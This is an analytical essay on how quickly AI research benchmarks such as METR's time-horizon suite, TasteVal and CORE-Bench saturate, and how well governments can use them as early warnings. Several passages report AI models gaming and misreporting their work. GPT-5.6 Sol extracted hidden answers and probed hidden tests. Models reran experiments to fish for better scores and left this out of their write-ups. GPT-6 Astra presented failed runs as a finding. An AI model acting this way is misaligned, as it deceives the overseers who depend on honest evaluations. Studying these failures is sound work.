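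The improvement from expanding METR's suite lasted about three weeks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The model solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. By that judgement, the suite had lasted 11 months from its first version in March 2025, or 14 months if the end date is the warning in May.

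When a suite is nearly saturated, small decisions in the analysis affect the results more. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

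A trigger set at a particular horizon, say 16 hours, would have the same uncertainty. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, a factor of 2.3 amounts to about 4.3 months. The trigger could go off that much too early or too late even if METR ran every test correctly. A trigger based on the doubling time would be steadier, but it takes several models to show that the trend has changed.

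Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. The time horizon varied greatly depending on whether METR counted such runs as failures, successes or missing data, so governments had no single number to compare with a threshold.

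METR does not measure every model. An evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and as of May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon. A government that relied on METR's chart alone could therefore miss the first model to cross its threshold for action.

### Harder tasks and slow feedback

METR published the harder tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested. Time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Cotra describes an earlier trend, between 2019 and 2025, in which they doubled every six months or slightly more.

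The 27-hour horizon is below the old suite's trend. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would have passed 60 hours by November. The old suite's estimates of the longest horizons may have been too high, which their wide error ranges allow, or the new tasks may be harder than old tasks of the same length. Either way, horizons from the two suites aren't directly comparable. A government that had written "20 hours" into a rule in February would have had to decide in November which suite to use for the rule.

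METR also added tasks that test judgement, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the ones that work. This is harder when nobody can quickly check the result, as with the choice of a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

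Scores on these tasks can still rise a lot, but the first task would give poor early warning. If reviewers only record whether a design is useful, models can improve for a year and still score zero. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks, but pass-or-fail scores on difficult work could easily stay flat and then jump, like some of the curves that Ott and colleagues studied.

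### What Anthropic used after its tests saturated

Laboratories' own research tests can saturate too. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document published with the model, that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. The tests could no longer help rule out that the model had reached the level of ability at which Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools.

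A survey can't saturate the way a test can, and the staff had used the model for real research, which no benchmark reproduces. But the survey covered only 16 people, all of whom worked for the company whose product they were judging. Even if they had been a random sample, a result of 0 out of 16 would be compatible with about one in six of all staff believing the opposite. The change also replaced a number that outside governments could in principle have checked with opinions that they couldn't.

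### TasteVal

Two suites from the second half of 2026 try to measure research taste, the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), the larger of the two, measures only the experimental part of taste, so it provides the problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between two agents to separate research taste from programming skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on one H100 (a chip for training AI models) or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe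 and Sherburn keep the details secret.

The expert baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature, then did a task under the same conditions as the models and with the same Coder, but without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task. This sets a stricter standard than an average expert's performance, although the baseline for any one task may rest on only two people.

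Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, generally with six runs per task, and scored them in two ways. The *performance multiplier* compares final results:

performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score)

The naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution. A model that matches the expert gets 1, and one that finishes halfway between the naive solution and the expert gets 0.5.

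The *compute multiplier* compares how much experimental computing each needed to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse:

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours to reach that score / model's chip-hours to reach it

Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, while the model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The performance multiplier is 1.5 and the compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Jaffe and Sherburn average the results over runs and tasks. For models far from the expert's level, they first compare the model with a closer reference model and then convert the result.

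Claude Opus 5.5 had the best compute multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. TasteVal's lifetime was therefore zero by the expert-baseline rule. At the recent rate of progress, models would have passed the experts about three and a half months before Opus 5.5 came out. Anyone waiting for models to pass the experts would have learned that they had from the paper that introduced the test.

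TasteVal isn't saturated in the stricter sense, however. Its makers chose tasks whose best achievable scores are far above what the experts reached, and scores are continuous, so it can still measure progress. It is worse at ranking individual models. On the seven tasks that both models accepted, Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.25 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 1.68, but their intervals overlap almost completely. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks and affects all the models in similar ways, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single score.

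There are two trends, and they differ by a factor of almost five.

| Measure | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since then |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 14.0 months | 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) |
| Performance multiplier | 14.6 months (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8) | 14.6 months, with no significant change |

Both can be correct, because research has diminishing returns. Late in a project, a lot of extra computing may improve the result only slightly, so a model that does slightly better can save a lot of computing. If the last doubling of computing time improves a result by 15% of the expert's score, a model that finishes 15% above the expert would have matched the expert in half the time, for a compute multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier doubles every 14.6 months, so it rises by 15% in 2.9 months. The compute multiplier would then also double in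 2.9 months, very close to the reported figure.

The same reasoning may explain part of the sharp break in the trend in December 2025. Early in a project, results improve roughly in step with computing time, so for weak models the compute multiplier and the quality of final results should grow at similar rates, and before the break they did. As models approach the expert's level, they reach the flat part of the curve, where the compute multiplier grows faster even if final results improve at the same pace. Jaffe and Sherburn treat the break as real, and it is statistically strong, but it appears in how much computing the models save and not in the quality of their final results.

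How much warning a government got would depend on which measure it used. By the fitted trends, a trigger set at half the expert's level would have gone off about 14.6 months before models caught up with the experts if it tracked final results, but only about 3 months before if it tracked compute efficiency. The tasks, models and experts are the same in both cases. Compute efficiency is closer to what governments worry about, since a laboratory whose models need half the computing per result can do twice as much research on its chips.

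TasteVal may make models look closer to automating research than they are, because its tasks have fast and reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had not worked under the harder conditions. If hiding the scoring method does roughly halve the multiplier, the models are only about three months further from automating research at the current pace of progress.

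The models also didn't produce new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The better runs mostly combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so TasteVal doesn't show that people are more original. People were better at accounting for chance. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

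In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. They have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would not close 90% of it until October 2030. A benchmark that tested only this skill would last years longer than TasteVal did, although TasteVal measures this skill among others.

### A suite with room left, and the lifetimes compared

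The other suite is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026). A model reads 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one in each pair. Its score is how often it agrees with experienced researchers, who first discussed their disagreements. Guessing would score 50%, Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and human agreement is an estimated 77%. The model had therefore covered little more than a third of the distance from guessing to human level. But that distance is only 27 points, and with 92 pairs the 95% margin of error on a single score is about 10 points either way. TASTE could therefore show that models had caught up with researchers, but not much of the progress in between. Because the score measures agreement with experts, a model that judged proposals better than they do would also lose points.

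Every research suite with a firm end date lasted less than 20 months, the median for the six general benchmarks. This is only weak evidence that research benchmarks saturate sooner, because few have a firm end date and the longest-lasting ones are the most likely to lack one. If MLE-bench still separates the best systems in December 2026, it will have lasted at least 26 months. There is better evidence that a suite's age at saturation is a poor guide to how much warning it gave. CORE-Bench lasted 15 months, but no time passed between its trigger and its end.

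| Suite | Released | Best result at launch | Expert baseline | End date and rule | Lifetime in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | September 2024 | About 20% | In effect 100% | Makers declared it solved at 95%, December 2025 | 15 |
| MLE-bench | October 2024 | 16.9% | Human leaderboard in each contest | No firm date | Not established |
| RE-Bench | November 2024 | Four times the experts' score at 2 hours, slightly below it at 8 | Expert attempts of 8 hours | Expert baseline at 2 hours, on release; no firm date at 8 | 0 at 2 hours |
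| METR's time-horizon suite | March 2025 | About 1 hour | Human times set each task's length | Nearly saturated, February 2026; unreliable above 16 hours, May 2026 | 11 or 14 |
| METR's version 1.1 alone | January 2026 | About 5 hours | As above | As above | Under 1, or 3 |
| PaperBench | April 2025 | 21.0% | 41.4% on three papers | No firm date | Not established |
| Anthropic's automated research tests | Internal | Internal | Varies by test | Mostly saturated, February 2026 | Not established |
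| TASTE | August 2026 | 60% | 77% | Below the baseline at release | Not established |
| TasteVal | October 2026 | 2.3 times expert compute efficiency | 1 | Expert baseline, on publication | 0 |
| METR's harder tasks | November 2026 | 27 hours | Human times set each task's length | Still in use | Under 1 so far |

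## Estimating how long a new benchmark will last

On the day a benchmark comes out, a government can only estimate how long it will last. It can base the estimate on the lifetimes of similar benchmarks, on an S-shaped curve that relates scores to AI capability, or on the growth of time horizons.

### Lifetimes of similar benchmarks

The simplest method is to list earlier benchmarks with their release and end dates, then look at the spread of their lifetimes rather than the average. Of the six general benchmarks released since 2018, four reached their human or expert baseline, after 13, 14, 20 and 39 months, an average of 21.5. But by the Kaplan–Meier estimate, 70% of such benchmarks reach their baseline by month 20, so a government that planned for the average would usually be late. For a four-in-five chance of finishing in time, it would have to finish within about 13 months. These odds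 are rough because they come from only six cases, but they are still a better guide than the average, which MMLU alone raises by almost six months.

Officials also have to decide which benchmarks are similar to the new one. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that age and size were the best predictors of saturation. Every benchmark is the same age on release day, so of the two, only size helps officials choose. Research suites tend to be small. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks and TasteVal has eight, so MMLU, with its thousands of questions, is a poor match for either.

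How long a benchmark lasts also depends on the best model's score at launch. When TasteVal came out, the best model had already beaten the experts, which nobody could have predicted from the lifetimes of past benchmarks. Comparing a new benchmark only with those that started at about the same score would help, but that soon leaves only one or two cases. Measuring how far scores have to rise is better, and requires a model of how scores grow.

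### An S-shaped curve

Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this pattern with a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a single capability number, and each benchmark has a single difficulty number. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope, *a*, sets how quickly the score rises as models improve. It is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, because models become able to solve them at different times.

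Converting scores to logits turns the curve into a straight line:

logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)) = *a* × (capability − difficulty)

A score of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1 and 90% is about 2.2. If capability rises by *g* points a year, the logit rises by *a* × *g* a year, so:

lifetime in years = (logit(end) − logit(start)) / (*a* × *g*)

The formula has no separate term for difficulty because the launch score already reflects it. A rise from 10% to 90% is 4.39 logits, which takes 15 months at 3.5 logits a year. When a model scores 50%, half of that rise is complete and 7.5 months remain. Doubling *g* halves both times.

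| Trigger score | Months until 90%, at 3.5 logits a year | Months until 90%, at 7 logits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Past benchmarks show which rates are realistic, but scores on tests with four answer options must first be adjusted for guessing, which gives 25%. A score of 43.9% is about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score, so the formula should treat it as 25%. The table shows the adjusted scores for MMLU and GPQA Diamond.

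| Benchmark | Rise in the best score | Months | Logits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% to 86.4% | 30 | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% to 48.4% | 13 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% to 87.7% | 13 | 2.9 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | About 20% to 95% | 15 | 3.5 |

The worked example's rate of 3.5 logits a year is therefore about the same as that of CORE-Bench, the only research-automation benchmark in the table. Part of the rise in CORE-Bench scores came from a better harness and corrected grading, but those changes ended the benchmark's usefulness just as better models would have.

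The end score needs to be chosen as carefully as the starting score. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests kept the highest legitimate score below 84%, so an estimate of when models would reach 90% would have given a date for a score they could not legitimately reach.

The logistic curve also assumes that the second half of the climb takes as long as the first. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tried logistic curves, Gompertz curves and straight lines on the best scores from 14 benchmarks, and used whichever fitted each benchmark best. A Gompertz curve rises fast at first and approaches its ceiling slowly. If a benchmark follows such a curve and takes 15 months to go from 10% to 90%, about nine of those months come after it reaches 50%, compared with 7.5 on a logistic curve.

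The formula works worst at very low launch scores, so lifetimes are hardest to estimate for the hardest new benchmarks, which look most promising as long-lasting warnings. At 3.5 logits a year, models need almost eight months to go from 0.1% to 1%, but a test with 100 tasks can't distinguish those scores. If the best model scores zero, the logit is minus infinity and the formula gives no lifetime.

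### How the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the curves

The research group Epoch AI estimates the slope and the growth rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of Ho and colleagues' work. The index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, much as an examination board can compare students who sat different papers. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' data had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. But because many models share benchmarks, a computer can search for the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores.

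Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version of the index, which includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since a score near either end is weak evidence of how good the model is. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates a range of plausible values for everything else. The calculation does not use release dates, so the index does not assume that newer models are better.

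Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still have different lifetimes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Multiplying each slope by this growth rate gives 1.1 logits a year for WeirdML and 2.9 for ARC-AGI. At those rates, going from 10% to 90% would take almost four years on WeirdML and 18 months on ARC-AGI.

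For a new benchmark, the slope is the least reliable part of the estimate, because nobody can estimate it well until models have scores across the middle of the curve. On release day, it has to come from similar benchmarks, so this method partly depends on the same record as the simpler one. Ho and colleagues think their method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores are on the flat part of the curve near zero. An official who relied on the estimated difficulty would expect the benchmark to last longer than it will.

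The index also gives each model a single capability score, even though models have different strengths. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress. Research-automation benchmarks mostly test software work, so forecasts for them should use the software figures.

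Forecasters can use other measures of capability in the same way. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The method predicts a model's rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. Almost every public model had a rating, but many lacked the benchmark scores.

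### Time horizons

When researchers know how long a benchmark's tasks take people, they can estimate its lifetime without a slope:

lifetime = doubling time × log₂(longest task / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of times the horizon must double to match the longest task. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. If a suite's longest tasks took 200 hours, the horizon would have to double 2.9 times. That would take about 10 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about 20 months if they double every seven months, as METR originally estimated.

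The same dataset can give quite different doubling times. In its January 2026 update, METR calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record but 130.8 days since 2023. A government therefore has to decide how much history to use, and that choice alone changes the estimated lifespan of a benchmark by about six months.

The formula also overestimates how long the suite will last, because a suite stops being reliable before the horizon reaches its longest task. METR's previous suite had tasks of up to about 30 hours, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the same proportion held for a suite with tasks of up to 200 hours, its measurements would become unreliable above about 107 hours.

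| Doubling time | Months from 27 to 200 hours | Months from 27 to 107 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| 4.3 months (130.8 days) | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| 6.5 months (196.5 days) | 18.7 | 12.8 |
| 7 months | 20.2 | 13.9 |

If this method and the S-curve agreed, that would add only modest evidence for either. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon well (R² = 0.85), so the two methods largely track the same progress.

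### How forecasts of benchmark scores have fared

The largest scored test of such forecasts is a survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Many of them were early in their careers in AI and expected very fast progress. Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
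|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% after OpenAI announced o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks. The other forecasts look worse in logits, which determine a benchmark's lifetime. On Cybench, forecasters expected a gain of 1.1 logits and models gained 2.1, so a lifetime based on the forecast would have been about twice as long as one based on the actual pace. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected a gain of 1.1 logits over o3's score and models gained 0.5, so the estimated lifetime would have been half as long as it should have been. OpenAI's February 2026 audit suggests that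 faulty questions held SWE-bench Verified scores down, although Epoch AI doubted this, because the forecast of 88% was above the highest score that correct solutions could earn.

Forecasts made in 2026 have mostly been too cautious. On 14 January, when the longest time horizon METR had reported was about five hours, Cotra predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. Five weeks later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra considered her forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

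The 27 hours that METR measured in November is close to Cotra's first forecast and far below her second, but it comes from the newer suite, so it isn't a clean test of either. Cotra had also predicted a top ECI score of 169 for the end of 2026, in effect one more year of the existing trend, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. Nearly all her benchmark predictions for 2025 had been too high, so her record doesn't show a constant bias that officials could correct for.

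Experts as a group did no better with time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the experts had expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

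*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that the pace at the time, with horizons doubling about every 3.5 months, was probably temporary. According to the post, companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing power. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with a return to seven-month doublings. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, though one could still come in 2027. A government that had planned for seven-month doublings would have expected a benchmark to last about twice as long as it would at the actual pace.

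### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

The time-horizon formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the results of 26 AI systems across METR's 228 tasks. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, which is a flexible curve. The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 of their measures.

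Such a flat stretch could make a lifetime estimate far too long. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, so the formula would give 14 months at the current pace, even though the tasks at both ends are about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the line is not guaranteed to stay straight beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's tasks covered. The 27-to-200-hour example lies almost entirely beyond that point. The suite could saturate within a few months if the curve is flat there, or last for years if it is unusually steep.

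The objection applies more to the number of hours than to the growth trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly, and after rescaling, their estimates matched METR's chart almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). They don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

Cotra gives a reason to expect that, among very long tasks, difficulty rises little with length. An hour of debugging is hard to split up because each step depends on the last, but people usually divide a project of several months into smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, a 1,000-hour task might be little harder for them than an 80-hour one. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a project well is itself a long task. But to the extent that it does, adding longer tasks to a suite would delay saturation by less than the formula predicts.

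Outside METR's suite, the link between human time and difficulty is weaker. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) compared the two on 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.42. When the researchers used the other benchmarks to predict task difficulty in one they had left out, as a government would have to do with a new benchmark, the correlation was similar on average but varied widely between benchmarks. The time-horizon method is therefore safest for suites of software tasks much like METR's.

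### When the growth rate changes

All three methods assume that the past pace of progress will continue, but it has already changed at least once. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A benchmark that lasts 15 months at the later pace would last 28 at the earlier one, so an estimate made just before the change would have been 13 months too long. The lifetimes of older benchmarks are out of date for the same reason. MMLU took 39 months to reach its baseline, which it did before the change, but would take about 21 at the later pace.

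Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve and checking how well each predicted later results. The ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index had all accelerated, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. An index based on WeirdML showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for those conditions. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. Still, the result is a reason not to apply the general growth rate to every research benchmark, particularly one whose tasks are hard to check automatically.

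The pace may have risen again in late 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June. Growth of 14 points a year from there would give about 168 by November, six points below Fable 5.2's 174. Some of that gap may come from Epoch AI recalculating the index as new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 in Jaeho Lee's analysis to 169 in Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November.

Growth should accelerate further as the target event approaches, when governments would have the least time left to respond. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent speed-up at that company to AI. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even a much milder speed-up would shorten the warning a benchmark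 gives.

Suppose progress starts at 3.5 logits a year and its pace doubles smoothly over each year. The climb from 10% to 90% then takes 10.8 months, instead of 15.1 at a constant pace, a reduction of 28%. The time left after the 50% trigger falls from 7.5 months to 4.6, a reduction of 39%. The remaining time shrinks proportionally more than the lifetime because progress is fastest after the trigger.

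A government could revise its estimate if progress accelerated, but detecting acceleration takes time. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method usually detected a sudden doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without acceleration. If the growth rate doubled on the day a model crossed a 50% trigger, only 3.8 months would remain until scores reached 90%, and detecting the change would take most of that time.

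## Whether saturation marks the automation of research

CORE-Bench saturated in December 2025, and METR's time-horizon suite had nearly saturated by February 2026. If saturation were a good stand-in for the target event, AI should have begun to speed up research at leading laboratories around then. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. AI agents still fail at complete research projects, but at least one laboratory seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

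### Complete research projects

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can discover something new, whereas CORE-Bench tested only whether it could reproduce a known result. The agent has to invent a new method of post-training, which means refining a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It has to think of the idea, write the code, run the experiments and keep going until it succeeds or gives up. Epoch AI then compares the result with a recent paper by human researchers that the agent has never seen. The first paper was on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

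Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither came close to matching the paper's results. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

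The agents' write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand.

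The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did no better than the SDPO paper, although they had probably seen it in training. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing its method without mentioning the paper. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

This is a single task, and the standard is high. Published methods are selected for success, and many competent human projects with the same computing budget would not have matched this one. A score of 15% therefore doesn't show that the models are worse than a typical researcher, but it does show that research benchmarks can saturate long before AI can do a whole project. When Epoch AI published these results in October 2026, CORE-Bench had been saturated for ten months, and a model was ahead of human experts at designing experiments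 on TasteVal.

Epoch AI found a similar gap in its own everyday work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics, using the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. Epoch AI dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

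In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its capabilities index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, neither met the employee standard.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has data on a much larger sample of real research work, the tasks its own researchers give to coding agents, and published the latest figures in November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results depend heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace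 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

These rates are less reliable than benchmark scores. OpenAI explains in an earlier report of the same name, from September, that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also changed what they delegated. If they learned to give agents only suitable tasks, success rates would rise even without better models. The rates would understate the models' improvement if researchers started delegating harder tasks.

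Even so, the figures are far below what benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from Epoch AI's capabilities index, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's data, which he takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the best model from any company on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The real horizons would therefore be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively.

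Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's 27-hour horizon from November is for 50% success, a much easier standard. At 80% success, its result for the Mythos preview in May was about 3 hours. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about six and a half hours by 1 September, which is a quarter of the horizon Naam criticises but still about 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Measurement error can't explain a gap that large, since the biggest error ErnestScribbler considered changes METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3.

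The choice of 80% matters more. Fitting the same kind of curve that METR uses to OpenAI's two sets of success rates gives a rough estimate of the horizon at other success rates. The calculation below treats tasks of two to four hours as taking 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours as taking 5.7.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
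| Estimated horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Estimated horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes and barely grew, which fits his claim that real work is falling further behind the forecasts. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, and at that rate it would double about every five months. The two horizons differ because success on real tasks falls slowly as tasks get longer. An agent may fail a ten-minute task because the request was vague or the task was impossible. If more than a fifth of requests were like that, no model could reach 80%. Naam answers an objection about impossible tasks in an addendum, but such requests still make the 80% horizon a poor measure of progress on real work.

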